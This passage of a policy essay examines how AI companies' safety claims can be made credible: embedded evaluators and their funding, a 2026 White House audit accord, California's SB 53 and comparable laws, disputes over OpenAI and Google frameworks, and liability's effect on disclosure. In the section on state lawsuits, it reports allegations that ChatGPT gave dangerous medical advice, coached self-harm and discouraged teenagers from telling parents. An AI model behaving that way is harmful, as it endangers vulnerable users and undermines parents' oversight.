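Embedded evaluators' lack of authority is a harder objection to answer. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement. Outsiders would probably notice if it did, especially just after a critical report, and their suspicion would do the company some harm. But they might not notice if Anthropic became slower to answer METR's questions.

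Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture, which has plenty of staff but takes money from the company it evaluates. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). If all of Anthropic's share went to Accenture in fees, it would come to about $200 million a year, well under 1% of Accenture's revenue. Faculty, the specialist business within Accenture that leads the work, could depend far more on those fees.

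Auditors can be more truthful when the company they audit doesn't choose or pay them and others check their work. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that had to submit pollution audits. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit even when the true level was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants also polluted less.

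The researchers changed several things at once, so they could not separate out the effect of who paid the auditors. Auditing AI models is also much harder than measuring smoke. Still, the auditors in both groups came from the same profession, and changing their incentives was enough to make them far more honest. That supports Anthropic's preference for pooled funding.

### The White House accord

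The US government has pushed companies towards outside audits without legally requiring them. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed an accord with President Trump on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as part of a self-regulatory approach.

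On 3 December, the companies and the president's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four goals of an accord that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that reviews by the companies' boards are also due in January.

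The companies must therefore hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Anthropic wrote in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. One company could hire a firm to write a private letter to its board, another could let in a team that publishes its findings, and both could claim to have an outside auditor.

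There is also no fine for missing a date. The dates are still an improvement on the voluntary White House commitments of 2023, which companies met unevenly. On 1 January anyone can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company that cannot will have missed a clear deadline.

### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also publish a report on each new model, including a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and the extent to which they used outside evaluators.

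The law also bars developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and it bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Both bans cover blog posts and interviews as well as formal reports. They don't cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

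The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example if an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon. It would normally not cover a false claim about how a chatbot treats teenagers. Companies may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of material they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years.

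New York's RAISE Act is similar. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it use it to show they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Published July 2025, with fines under the AI Act possible from August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Follow and send to the EU's AI Office |
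| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European fines are far larger, but the public sees less. Companies send their full frameworks and model reports to officials and have to publish only summaries, and only where doing so helps to reduce the risk. This may make companies more candid with officials, and Byrne hopes confidential disclosure to Parliament would have the same effect. But confidential reporting does little to make companies' public statements more credible unless officials say publicly what they found.

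California's fine is small for companies of this size. Gallagher notes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic was reportedly approaching $20 billion in annual revenue early in 2026. At that rate, it took in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Fines for a single statement are therefore unlikely to deter a company that could gain weeks of sales from that statement. The larger penalty would be an official finding that the company had misled the public, which customers, investors and rivals would hear about.

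### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "High" in cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group for which Gallagher writes, argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model with that rating, and that OpenAI had released the model without adequate ones. OpenAI wrote in the system card's introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards", and acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

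OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading creates a problem even if it is correct. According to Gallagher, the company says it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy, so a safeguard that applies only once a model has shown that ability may never apply. Readers of the framework who thought a high cybersecurity rating was enough to trigger the safeguard would have been relying on protection that OpenAI did not think it had promised.

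The law's good-faith exception covers statements, but failing to follow a published framework is a separate violation, so the exception might not help OpenAI. Only California's Attorney General can sue, however, and that office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. No public finding or fine over this complaint seems to have followed.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". In his view, a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, describe it honestly and either follow it or change it. Such light requirements also make an unresolved complaint more damaging to the law. If officials leave a dispute about plain wording unanswered for ten months, other companies may conclude that their frameworks are still voluntary.

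A similar dispute arose that month over Google, whose framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves a model. On 12 February, Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then said that Google had run additional ones. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. No independent body was responsible for settling either dispute before the companies released the models.

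### The states' suits over ChatGPT

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in state courts. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the states sued under consumer protection laws, which long predate modern AI and cover ordinary misleading claims about a product. Iowa alleged that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or themselves, while appearing compassionate. Arizona alleged that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents.

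Some of these allegations concern harm and others concern deception. A state could prove that ChatGPT hurt a teenager without proving that OpenAI had said anything false. To show deception, it needs to identify what OpenAI told people and show that this was misleading and, usually, that it would have mattered to a consumer. The Arizona Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of "Deceiving Arizonans about the Safety of ChatGPT" in the full title of its announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI*.

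In a separate complaint filed in June, Florida disputes, among other statements, those on OpenAI's web page about parental controls. The Florida Attorney General's Office claims personal knowledge only of what the defendants said in public, and rests its other allegations on "information and belief". This is a common legal formula, but it fits the problem here, because anyone can read what OpenAI told parents, while the best evidence of whether it was true is inside the company. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over such evidence, which no outside evaluator can do.

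OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It said the version for teenagers has safeguards designed to reduce exposure to content such as self-harm and violence, and that users under 18 need a parent's permission. A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

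California's Attorney General filed another suit in November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could put the public at risk, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the states' claims in these suits are true, so the suits are not evidence that a company lied.

Such suits can cost far more than a fine under SB 53. In August Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state over children's safety on its social media platforms. That is 18,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of the California law. A company that considers only its legal exposure therefore has more reason to be careful about what it tells parents than about its statements on biological weapons.

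### Whether liability teaches companies to say less

A company can respond to the threat of a lawsuit by making its statements more accurate, by saying less, or by qualifying every claim so heavily that nobody could prove it false. Courts often treat vague statements such as "we take safety seriously" as puffery, which no reasonable customer would rely on, so lawyers have a reason to replace specific claims with vague ones.

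Anthropic may already have done something similar. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, rather than use its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards for them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, including the promise to pause, which Anthropic dropped two months later. On this account, the law did not make Anthropic's best-known promise enforceable because the company left it out of the document that the law enforces.

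The public lost the chance to hold Anthropic legally to its detailed policy, but no information, since the company did not hide the policy. The ban on misleading statements would still apply if Anthropic described its voluntary policy falsely. But openly withdrawing a promise does not mean the promise was false when the company made it.

American shareholders have sued over misleading statements for decades, so securities law offers a longer record. *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (Skinner, 1994) found that companies gave investors early notice of about 25% of very bad quarterly results, compared with fewer than 10% of other results. Skinner suggests that companies did this partly because they feared lawsuits, since a company that warns investors early has misled them for less time.

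Being sued seems to have the opposite effect. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) found that companies provided less information after shareholders sued them over their disclosures. The companies may have learned that future plaintiffs could quote their forecasts against them.

Changes in the law give somewhat better evidence, because companies did not choose them, but the results conflict on whether the risk of being sued discourages or encourages disclosure. Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018) found that companies issued more forecasts after US states made one kind of shareholder suit harder to bring. Houston, Lin and colleagues (2019) found that companies issued fewer forecasts when court rulings lowered their risk of being sued.

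Evidence is also mixed on whether liability produces only boilerplate. Nelson and Pritchard (2016) examined the lists of risks that companies give investors. Before these lists became compulsory in 2005, companies facing a higher risk of lawsuits listed more risks, updated the wording more from year to year, and wrote more readably than other companies. The gap shrank once the lists were compulsory, mainly because the other companies improved.

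Drug labels are a worse precedent, because a manufacturer has little to lose by adding a doubtful side effect and may face a lawsuit for omitting a real one. Duke, Friedlin and Ryan (2011) counted the side effects on more than 5,600 American drug labels and found an average of about 70 per label and 525 on one label. Doctors have trouble telling which of 70 warnings matter, and readers of a system card would have similar trouble if it attached the same caveat to every claim.

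A deception suit led one drug company to publish more about its trials. In 2004 New York's Attorney General sued GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of concealing studies of the antidepressant Paxil in children. The company denied wrongdoing but settled within three months, paying $2.5 million and agreeing to post summaries of its clinical trials online. The money was trivial for a company of that size, but doctors could then look for unfavorable results themselves. A settlement with OpenAI could similarly require it to publish its tests on teenagers' conversations, which would do more for its credibility than a payment.

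These cases suggest that companies have the most reason to stay silent when the law punishes false statements but doesn't require any particular ones. SB 53 requires some documents, so a large developer can't lawfully publish nothing, but the developer decides how specific its framework is. Legislators could reduce the incentive to be vague by specifying what the documents must contain, such as the results of named tests or the conditions under which a risk rating lapses. They would then have to keep these requirements up to date, and Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball's argument that AI changes too quickly for legislators to define the best standards.

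### Protecting honest mistakes

Even a well-calibrated company that makes many specific claims will get some wrong. If the law punished every error, such a company could face more penalties than one that never said anything definite.

SB 53's exception deals with this by requiring both good faith and reasonableness. Anthropic's February 2026 rating for biological weapons is a useful test case, although nobody appears to have brought a claim over it. The company seems to have believed the rating, so it could probably show good faith. It is less clear that the rating was reasonable, because a court could ask whether a careful company would have checked that its filters ran everywhere before relying on them. Without the reasonableness requirement, companies would have an incentive not to look for problems, because a company that avoids learning about a problem can't knowingly misstate it.

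Since 1995, American securities law has generally protected a public company from liability to private investors for a forecast if the company includes "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong, or if the investors cannot prove that it knew the forecast was false. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that technology and drug companies issued more forecasts after the law changed, especially companies at greater risk of being sued. The protection does not cover a company's first sale of shares to the public, so Anthropic could not rely on it when it wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for faster AI progress. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to amend the filing once it had decided that the threshold was met.

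Aviation regulators go further by rewarding people who report their own errors. NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and other aviation workers since 1976. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and the regulator can still record the violation.

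A similar rule for AI companies could reduce the penalty for a false safety statement if the company corrected it publicly within a fixed period after discovering the error. This would give a company more reason to disclose a mistake that nobody else knows about. The company would need to keep dated records of when it learned of the problem, and officials would need access to them. Otherwise, it could get the reduced penalty by lying about when it discovered the error.
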